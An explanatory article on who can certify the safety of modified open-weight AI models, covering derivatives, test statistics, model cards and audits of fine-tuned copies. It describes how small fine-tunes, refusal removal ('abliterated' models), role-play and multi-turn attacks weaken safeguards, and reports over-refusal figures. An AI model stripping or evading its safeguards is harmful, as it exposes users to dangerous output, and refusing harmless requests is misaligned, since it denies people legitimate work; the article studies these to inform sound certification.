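# Who may certify that a modified open-weight AI model is safety aligned

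## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the parties involved

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Alibaba, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI release such models. Other people alter them to suit a trade or a language, to fit a smaller computer, or to remove behaviour they dislike. Many publish the result, sometimes with a claim that it is safe. It is unsettled who can certify such a claim, because one organisation built the model, another changed it, and a third may have changed it again.

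### Weights and safety training

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those operations. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights.

A developer sets a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text in batches, and after each batch an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give its replies. Safety training is the part of this further training that aims to prevent harm. Its most visible effect is that the model refuses some requests, such as those for help with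 a crime. It also shapes less obvious behaviour, such as directing a person who mentions chest pain to the emergency services.

All of this training is stored in the same set of numbers, so the file has no separate safety component that a later user could check. Companies that keep their weights private add outer protections, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch such filters off. They also compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

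### Ways of changing a model

Full fine-tuning continues training a model on new examples and can change all of its weights. A firm with several thousand recorded conversations can use it to make a general model good at a particular kind of conversation. The method usually needs memory several times the size of the model.

A modifier can instead train a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the original weights, which takes less computation and leaves those weights unchanged. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the modifier trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the modified model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers against 16.8 million in W, which is less than one per cent. Modifiers often publish the adapter by itself. A user then downloads the base model from one account and the adapter from another,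 and the combined model they run may be one that neither publisher has uploaded.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture and needs no training. In the simplest version, the modifier averages the corresponding weights. The merged model has several parents, which may have had quite different safety training.

Quantization stores each weight less precisely, commonly in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks a model of 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14, small enough to fit on one good graphics card. The model's behaviour generally stays close to the original, though the rounding changes almost every weight slightly.

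Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. It transfers behaviour without copying weights, so a distilled model falls outside the usual definition of a derivative of the model it imitates. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) told annotators to count a model as derived if its maker had trained, quantized or merged another model's weights, but not if it only used the same architecture or code. This definition can be awkward in practice. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several existing Qwen models on outputs of its own R1 model, and under this definition they are derivatives of Qwen, although much of their behaviour came from R1.

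Some modifiers set out to remove refusals, and they usually advertise this with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Thousands of these versions are on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and hundreds come from gpt-oss alone. OpenAI had expected such modifications, so it delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model on malicious tasks to see how dangerous an altered copy could become. A modifier who labels a model "uncensored" is not claiming that it is safe. Well-meaning modifiers are a harder case for certification, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

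These changes also accumulate as people modify models that are already derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that some ran through many generations.

### How many derivatives there are

In late October 2026 Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. An article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, gives download figures from the platform's summer report. In that report, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. A certifier could therefore cover nearly all downloads by examining only that 1.5 per cent, but this is still about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models then on the platform, far too many to examine by hand.

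Derivatives are concentrated in a few families of base models, of which Alibaba's Qwen is the largest. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. By August there were 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The latest figure, over 170,000, is consistent with that daily rate. It comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, as covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

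These totals depend heavily on who is counting and how. In the same week of August that Hugging Face published its count of 151,448, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's own March count rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Nobody has a full register of derivatives, and none of these counts include derivatives that were never uploaded.

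A table on the platform, *hf derivatives monthly*, counts derivatives by type for the twenty organisations whose models people modify most. In the June 2026 version, Qwen and Google together had almost half of the roughly 424,000 derivatives. Of Qwen's 134,553, about 70 per cent were adapters, 21 per cent fine-tuned models and 7 per cent quantized copies. The table shows zero merged models for all twenty organisations, which is very unlikely to be correct, so merges were probably counted under another heading. The mix of types varies widely between base models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives the example of an IBM Granite model with eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized.

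Quantized copies matter more than their share of the count suggests. On the October list, DeepSeek's own upload of its V4.1 Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version from an academic group, ISTA-DASLab, had 1.38 million. An "uncensored" and quantized version of one of Alibaba's image models had 2.18 million. People who use popular models therefore often run files that the base developer neither made nor tested.

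### The four parties

The base developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. It decides what goes into the training, which tests to run, what to document and whether to publish the model. It knows more than anyone else about how the base model came to behave as it does. But Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that after release others can fine-tune, merge, quantize and re-upload the model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge, and that no information about the derivatives reaches the developer.

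The modifier is whoever makes a derivative. Modifiers choose the data and the method, and they write the description that goes with the upload. They know what they changed, but they seldom have the base developer's training data or full test results, so they may be unable to tell what else their change has affected. Some are companies or university groups. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, cites Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medical use. Many others are private individuals. Hugging Face estimates that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, largely because of people who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. A modifier need not be a person. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 software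 that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the platform's new repositories.

The host stores the files and offers them for download. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal software project, writes that a host controls the information it displays about a model's origin, the security checks it runs on uploaded files and the access restrictions it enforces. The host also knows which account uploaded each file and when, but it cannot tell from this how the model behaves. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation, including evidence of testing, before accepting an upload, but adds that this might make the host a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

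In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the main host, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the purchase is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the platform will continue to support open models "from every model builder". But Nvidia also releases open-weight models, so if Hugging Face certified models under its ownership, it would be judging both its owner's products and those of its owner's competitors.

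The deployer puts the model to use and decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. The deployer knows the setting and the people in it. Of the four parties, it generally knows the least about where the weights came from, and it relies on what the others have written.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the law may divide them differently. The EU AI Act, for instance, places many duties on a "provider", roughly whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name.

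### The hospital's copy

Suppose a laboratory releases a base model with a report on its pre-release safety tests, including tests of how often the model refused dangerous requests. A firm that sells software to clinics fine-tunes the model on transcripts of appointment calls so that it can book, move and cancel visits. The firm uploads the result and writes "safety aligned" in the description. A volunteer quantizes the firm's version to 4 bits so that it can run on modest hardware, then uploads it under a new name with the same description, including the "safety aligned" label. A hospital finds the volunteer's copy, which fits on its one spare graphics card, and connects it to its telephone line and booking system.

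There are now three models. The laboratory tested the one it released and has never seen the other two. The firm's "safety aligned" label refers to the fine-tuned version, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the firm tested anything or assumed that the laboratory's safety training was still in place. The volunteer probably checked that the quantized copy loads and gives sensible answers. Nobody has tested the safety of that copy, which will answer the hospital's telephone, although its page carries a safety label and names the laboratory's original model, which has a respectable safety report.

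No one involved has lied, except possibly the firm. Each passed along a statement that was at least arguable about one model file, but the statement ended up attached to another. The hospital needs to know what this particular copy will do if a patient calls to move an appointment and mentions in passing that her chest has hurt since the morning, and whose word it may rely on for that.

### Three senses of "may certify"

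The answer depends on what "may" means, which can refer to legal permission. A statute can reserve certification to bodies that a public authority has approved, and the owner of a certification mark can decide who may use it. Where no such rule applies, the firm and the volunteer can write "safety aligned" on a web page, like anyone else, subject to the general law on false claims.

It can also refer to ability, meaning whether someone can find out if the claim is true. That takes the exact file, suitable tests, enough computing power and some understanding of how appointment calls go wrong. The volunteer has the file but perhaps little else. The firm has the transcripts and knows the trade but may never have run the 4-bit copy. An outside testing laboratory could do the work if the hospital shared its copy and described how it planned to use it.

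The question of who may certify a model can also be about whether the certificate deserves belief. That depends on who paid for it, what the certifier stands to lose by being wrong, and how accurate its earlier certificates have proved.

A party often has only some of the three. The firm is free to vouch for its own product and knows it well, but it earns money when hospitals believe the label. A public agency might have full legal power to certify and no stake in the sale, yet lack the staff to test even one model properly. A university group might test the volunteer's copy carefully, publish both failures and successes, and be the most believable source the hospital could find, but its finding would have no legal standing, and a regulator or insurer could disregard it.

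## What a claim of safety alignment must say before it can be certified

Certifying a model means stating, as an independent party, that it meets a specified requirement. The label "safety aligned" on the volunteer's page doesn't specify a requirement. Suppose three testers examine the hospital's copy. The first asks for a poison recipe, and the model refuses. The second poses as a patient and mentions chest pain, and the model books an appointment for Thursday. The third asks it to sort callers by probable religion, and it does. The testers could agree on all of these results and still disagree about whether the model is safety aligned.

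A certifier can check a narrower claim, which must at least specify the file, the property, the test, the pressure testers applied, the pass threshold, any comparison model, and the date or event that ends the claim's validity.

### Which file, and which property

A claim of safety alignment must identify the model by something more exact than its name, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, because one name can refer to more than one model or file. In March 2025, researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that they had fine-tuned on about 50,000 examples (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). Six months later, Huawei and Zhejiang University released a different version of R1 under the same name (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model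 to Meet China's AI Content Rules*). A test report on "DeepSeek-R1-Safe" could refer to either. One developer may also publish several files of the same model. NVIDIA's catalogue page *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) offers a 16-bit file for further training and research and directs people who want to deploy the model to a separate 4-bit file.

The property can be a capability or a propensity. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, and a propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes training that reduced a model's propensity to help with attacks, with no sign that it reduced its knowledge. Scale, which sells training data and model testing, gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning extra safety training. The model's risk score on 500 dangerous prompts fell from 25.8 to 15.3, where lower is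 better, while its accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

When a model's weights are open, a claim about its propensity covers only the file as it stands, because the next person to modify it may undo the refusals. A claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability is more informative about future copies, but it is harder to support. Testers have to try to bring the capability out, as OpenAI did with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

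The claim must also state whether it covers a model or a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions in research, law and technical standards and found that most blur the boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court found the developers at fault, not the underlying model, because the components they had added led the model to produce the material.

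At the hospital, the system includes the instructions that precede every call, the booking software and any rule that transfers a caller to a nurse. Testing the volunteer's file alone does not test that system. If the system passes a test because a filter catches the word "chest", the hospital has learned little about the file.

### What pressure the testers applied

Researchers at Cisco attacked eight open-weight models from eight developers. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. Even an accurate pass rate from single-message tests could badly overstate how well a model resists a persistent user.

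An attacker can retrain an open-weight model as well as try to manipulate it through prompts. Few developers seem to test for the risks specific to open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set out four evaluation practices suited to such models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 for them. One family met all four, and most met none.

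A claim does not have to cover every kind of pressure. The hospital may care mainly about ordinary callers who are frightened, vague or hard of hearing. In that case, the certificate should state that testers did not try to break the model, so that nobody reads it as evidence of how the model responds to attackers.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failure. Let p be the chance that the model fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

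p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure are therefore still compatible with one failure per 1,000 uses.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 320 | 0.93% | 0.94% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.010% |

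One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per 1,000. No number of trials brings it to zero, so tests like these cannot justify certifying that a model "will not" do something. The claim must include a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled. If they draw 3,000 real appointment calls at random and one caller in 500 mentions an urgent symptom, the sample will contain about six urgent calls. Even if the model handles every call correctly, the bound on its failure rate is 39 per cent for urgent calls, compared with 0.1 per cent for calls in general. To support a claim that the model fails on at most one in 1,000 urgent calls, the testers need about 3,000 urgent calls.

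Rewording the same call 3,000 times does not give 3,000 independent trials, because the model may treat all the versions alike. Adversarial users are a worse problem, because they do not choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail, a random test of 3,000 prompts would miss every such prompt about 74 per cent of the time, and the model would pass. An attacker who finds one can use it on every call and post it online, and the failure rate for those who use it may then be close to 100 per cent. If the model can be downloaded, the attacker can also search for such prompts on a private machine for as long as they like.

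For adversarial use, then, a certificate is more informative if it reports who attacked the model, with what methods and tools, for how many hours or attempts, whether they could retrain it, and how far they got. The figure 3/n is the wrong one for this use. These details do not yield a failure rate, but they let a reader compare the testers' effort with what a likely attacker would put in.

### One checkpoint or the recipe behind it

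The calculation so far concerns one fixed file, but many firms retrain whenever they have new data, and each retraining produces a new file. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, studied how much can change between training runs. They call the model that one run produces a checkpoint. The recipe is everything that determines the result apart from chance, including the base model, the data, the training settings and the software. The random seed introduces chance by affecting, for example, the order of the training examples.

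They trained nine models, with between 110 million and 14.8 billion parameters, each on four amounts of data. They ran each of these 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. The task was to detect invented answers to questions. Runs were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on genuine answers and the accuracy on invented ones, so guessing would score 0.50. A run failed if it scored below 0.70.

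Many runs failed even when a recipe's average score passed. One recipe had a mean score of 0.884, comfortably above the passing threshold, yet 12 of its 59 runs failed, several with scores close to guessing. Approving every recipe with a mean above the threshold would have passed 27 of the 36, including 15 that failed in more than one run in ten.

The base model did not determine the failure rate either. Mistral-7B failed in 21 per cent of runs under one recipe and 2 per cent under another. The data mattered just as much. A procedure for the small model BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogue.

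There are therefore two failure rates: how often a checkpoint mishandles calls, and how often a training recipe produces a bad model. A certificate for the firm's January model is no evidence about its February model unless someone has also measured the recipe's failure rate. If one run in five goes wrong and the firm retrains every month without checking, the chance of at least one bad model in a year is about 93 per cent. Testing each new model before use would catch most of the bad ones, so a certificate for a single model can still be good for that model.

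For recipes, Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card". The trainer sets the pass threshold, the tolerated failure rate and the number of runs in advance, counts every failure, including those in runs that would normally be discarded, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate as above. The claim counts as "established" only if the bound is within the tolerance. With no failures, this takes 22 runs for a tolerance of 10 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and 459 runs for 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Nine of the 36 recipes met the looser standard after 59 runs.

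The experiments mostly concern classifiers, and the bar was accuracy on one task. They show that reruns can differ sharply, but they do not measure how much a chat model's refusals or emergency advice vary between runs. The paper also warns against reading an "established" verdict as a safety certificate, because the verdict covers only one bar on one set of test data.

### Compared with what, and valid until when

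"No less safe than the base model" is a different claim from "safe". It is often easier to test, because the tester can give both models the same prompts and look for cases that only the derivative gets wrong. It is also useful to a modifier who wants to know whether fine-tuning has done damage. But it can be true of an unsafe derivative if the base is also unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against DeepSeek's R1. No derivative of R1 could do worse on that test, so even one trained to be as harmful as possible would count as no less safe than its base.

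Small losses in safety can also add up along a chain of derivatives. If each of five modifiers shows that their version is at most one percentage point worse than its parent, the last may be five points worse than the original. So a comparative claim should name one fixed reference model and the largest permitted loss.

The claim should lapse when anyone changes the weights. It should also have an end date, because it can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. Attackers discover new methods, modifiers can train on a test once it is public, and the hospital may connect the same model to a new tool that lets it cancel prescriptions.

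For the hospital's copy, a minimum claim might run as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

> This exact 4-bit file, with the hospital's instructions and booking tool, tells callers who mention any symptom on the emergency department's list to seek urgent help. In 3,000 independent test calls sampled from a stated range of such callers, it gave this advice every time, which supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The firm's 16-bit version also gave it every time. Nobody tested deliberate attacks. The claim expires after twelve months, or earlier if the file, instructions or tools change.

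This is much less impressive than "safety aligned", but another laboratory could repeat the test and find that it is false.

### What published model cards contain

A model card is the description that accompanies a published model. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6 per cent had a card, 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields, and 21.2 per cent stated an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the developer prohibits or restricts. The researchers searched for safety content using keywords as broad as "environment" and "availability", so the 75.2 per cent figure may well be too high.

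Much of the safety content was useless to a tester. A typical statement was that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test procedure, observed failures or description of the conditions in which safety gets worse. Chae and colleagues call these "non-operational safety claims". More popular models did not have fuller documentation. Information about retraining is even scarcer. Choi and colleagues surveyed the cards of 300 fine-tuned models and found that three reported results from more than one run and none reported how often runs fail.

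Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for modified models. The publisher would list the base model and any other models that shaped the derivative, for example by generating its training data, and describe each stage of safety training. The card would also record how the model behaved when users made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction or built up to it over several turns. The publisher would state the size of the test set, whether people or another model judged the answers, any known failures and untested areas, and the effort needed to bypass the safeguards. Each card would apply to only one release and checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace the card, and could not simply copy the base model's.

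That rule alone would have kept the "safety aligned" label off the volunteer's copy, if the volunteer had followed it. The card is weaker as a basis for certification. It identifies the model only by name and version, makes numerical benchmarks optional and sets no pass mark. A publisher can tick a box for "resists role-play jailbreaks" after ten attempts or ten thousand. Chae and colleagues state that the card is a disclosure, not a guarantee, so a certifier could use it as an application form but would still have to do the testing.

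### Three derivatives sold as safer

*MAI-DS-R1* (Microsoft, 2025) is the model card for another derivative of DeepSeek's R1, released in April 2025. Microsoft trained the derivative on 110,000 examples about safety and refusal and about 350,000 on topics with reported biases. The stated aim was to "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and to strengthen protection against harm. The tests used 3,300 prompts in eleven languages on topics that R1 had blocked, and 320 harmful queries.

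Measured against the minimum claim, the card describes the property and the test material well. Its written conclusion on harm is only that the model did better than R1 and R1-1776, a rival derivative from the company Perplexity. Even a perfect score on 320 randomly drawn queries would not have ruled out a failure rate of almost one in 100. The card also places medical advice out of scope, so the hospital could not rely on it. In one place in the summary, Microsoft writes that the model "blocked" 99.3 per cent of the samples on sensitive topics but evidently means that it answered them, so a certifier who copied that sentence would certify the opposite of the result.

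Huawei disclosed more about how its model handles disguised requests. According to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, the company said DeepSeek-R1-Safe was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful content, in which it included politically sensitive material. When testers disguised the requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, the figure fell to 40 per cent. Huawei's overall score was 83 per cent, 8 to 15 per cent better than the models it chose for comparison. A buyer who saw only one of these three figures on a label would form a very different picture of the model depending on which it was. The overall score depends on the test's mix of plain and disguised prompts, which may not resemble the mix a deployer will meet.

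Scale's hardened Nemotron models come with the most usable figures, partly because Scale AI paired dangerous requests with similar harmless ones, which exposes a model that scores well on safety by refusing everything. As Lightning's risk score fell, its over-refusal score rose from 8.0 to 12.5 per cent. These results apply with "thinking" on, meaning that the model reasons before it answers. With thinking off, the hardened model's risk score was 38.1, well above the 25.8 that the unhardened model scored with thinking on. If a hospital turned thinking off to answer callers faster, the better results would not cover its use of the model, even though the model file was the same.

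Scale also trained a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by guessed traits such as religion or national origin. On 260 such requests, refusals on the first try rose from 8 to 59 per cent, while the model still completed 99.8 per cent of lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. The claim that the model is safer than before is well supported, but it would be false to claim that it does not profile people, because it still failed to decline about two profiling requests in five.

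### Whose values the certificate states

Microsoft and Huawei modified the same base model, R1, in opposite directions. Microsoft's test requires a model to answer questions about Chinese politics that R1 would have blocked, while Huawei's requires it to decline them, so no amount of training can make one model pass both. The two companies agree on much else, such as refusing to help with illegal activity.

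The difference comes from the authority behind each requirement. Reuters reports that Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before public release. Zhejiang University and Huawei's own project description, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes training data based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Microsoft faces no such rule in its home market, but it warns operators in its model card that the model's answers on Chinese governance or history may break local laws elsewhere. Certifying a model as safe without qualification would require choosing between these standards. A certifier could avoid that choice by certifying that the model conforms to a named set of rules, and readers who reject those rules could still learn something true from the certificate.

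Requirements that are less political also involve value choices. Scale's profiling test rests on a view of which uses of personal traits are lawful, and the law on this varies between countries. Someone also has to decide whether a lower risk score is worth 4.5 more refusals per hundred harmless requests, and an intelligence analyst might well answer differently from a chemistry teacher.

The tolerated failure rate is a choice of the same kind. Missing one emergency in 1,000 urgent calls may be better than an overworked receptionist manages, or it may be more than any patient would accept if asked. The firm selling the software has an interest in a lenient figure. Choi and colleagues want the card to record who set the bar and the tolerance and who accepted them for the deployment. They suggest that an organisation's existing governance committee could review both beforehand. At the hospital,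 clinicians and perhaps patients would then see the number before the model answers its first call.

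## Whether a base model's safety evidence carries over to its derivatives

Few modifiers can afford thousands of test calls for every file they publish. The volunteer's page names a base model that a laboratory has already tested, so the hospital might be tempted to reason like this:

1. The base model passed its safety tests.
2. The derivative differs little from the base model.
3. Models that differ little behave alike on safety.
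4. Therefore the derivative is safe.

Anyone who copies a "safety aligned" label from a base model's page to a derivative's page assumes that the base model's safety evidence also applies to the derivative. If that were true, one good certificate for a popular base model could cover thousands of derivatives.

The base model's safety results may be weaker than "passed" suggests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested four base models from Meta and Alibaba, which scored between 55.0 and 64.6 on a scale where 100 means that a model never goes along with a harmful prompt. The tests may also have missed the property that matters. If the laboratory tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests but not how it handles calls about chest pain, the hospital inherits no evidence about those calls.

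### Small changes with large effects

A little further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even though most derivatives look close to their base when measured by the number of weights changed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this. Fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024). Those examples were an attack, but ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened safety, though less, which is more awkward for certification. Qi and colleagues concluded that even impeccable safety training might not survive fine-tuning.

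One explanation researchers have proposed is that safety training may act mainly on the first few words of a reply, so a small change to how replies begin can affect everything after. Another is that a model's weights sit in a "safety basin", a region where small changes to the weights don't reduce safety but outside which safety drops sharply. If so, the size of a change matters less than whether it moves the weights out of the basin.

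Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always do lasting damage to safety, though. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was less safe on average.

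Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also answered dangerous questions that way. The automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same Canadian research council, found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could shift the safety results. A certifier could therefore wrongly fail a derivative as well as wrongly pass one.

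### An audit of published derivatives

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), examined derivatives that other people had published. They chose four popular base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face, which together had about 2,700 tagged derivatives. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each remaining derivative's description covered its task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the descriptions of the best-documented derivatives and picked a varied handful for each base model. They deliberately included some whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data.

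The main audit covered only two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 14 models in total, including the base models. It used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four categories: compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, excessive refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The headline scores come from the roughly 40 per cent of prompts not used to build the study's repair patch.

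The table gives each derivative's change from its base model in points out of 100. A minus sign means that the derivative did worse.

| Derivative | Base family | Safety | Cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
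| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report a mean safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. That average includes a model missing from the table, the version of Llama-3.2-1B from before Meta's instruction and safety training. It scored 17.5 points below the trained version, but it is that version's ancestor, not its derivative. Without it, the mean loss is 3.1 points, and much of that comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The other six models lost about 1.3 points on average. The mean loss on cyber misuse shrinks even more, from 4.8 points to 0.6.

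The Qwen family's average safety score rose by 0.7 points, but its derivatives also became more likely to refuse harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had both the largest safety gain and the largest increase in needless refusals, so it may simply have refused more requests of every kind. A hospital that compared only the safety results would choose this model, even though it might refuse harmless requests such as booking appointments.

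The spread matters more to a certifier than the averages. One who assumed that a Llama derivative had inherited its base's score could be wrong by 14 points in one direction or 6 in the other. Knowing the modifier's stated purpose would not have helped much in predicting the change. "Abliterated", whose maker set out to remove refusals, lost 1.9 points, while Sushi-Coder, a coding model, lost 13.5. Abliterated may have lost so little because the researchers gave every model the same instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. Using the same instructions made the comparison fair, but the results do not show how each derivative behaves with its usual ones.

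These figures are rough because three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of nearly 276,000 responses. A difference of a point or two therefore means little. The sample of models is also small and favours well-documented ones. The audit shows that inheritance can fail badly, but it does not estimate how often it fails across Hugging Face.

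The audit also came close to directly testing the premise that similar models behave alike. Refusal in a language model is associated with a pattern of internal activity, which researchers represent as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Han and Takahashi measured how far this direction had turned between each base model and its derivatives, and how much some of the weights had changed. The amount of turning was only weakly associated with the overall loss. In Sushi-Coder the direction had hardly turned, yet the model's average over the four axes was 13.8 points below its base's. Han and Takahashi advise against using such measurements to decide whether to release a model. So far, certifiers have no easier measure of closeness that could replace testing the derivative.

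### Repairing a derivative after the fact

A modifier might try to restore safety that a derivative has lost. Han and Takahashi built a patch for this, a small adapter that strengthens safety-related activity. They derive it once from the base model and can then add it to any derivative of that base without further training.

On the Llama family, the patch raised the mean safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the base model's 55.8. It was less successful across all four axes, where it recovered about 55 per cent of the average loss and left three of the seven derivatives with a lower overall score than before. On the Qwen family it recovered about 36 per cent. For derivatives of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety improved by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and the overall average dropped slightly. An older method, RESTA, matched the patch's overall gain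 on the Llama models, with a smaller safety gain but no increase in needless refusals.

The prompts used to build and test the patch came from the same benchmarks, and nobody tried adaptive attacks against the patched models. More basically, the patched model is another derivative. A modifier who applied the patch and then claimed the base model's safety would again be arguing that safety carries over, with one more change to account for. For high-stakes uses, Han and Takahashi call for testing the model with and without the patch before deciding whether to release it.

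### Emergent misalignment

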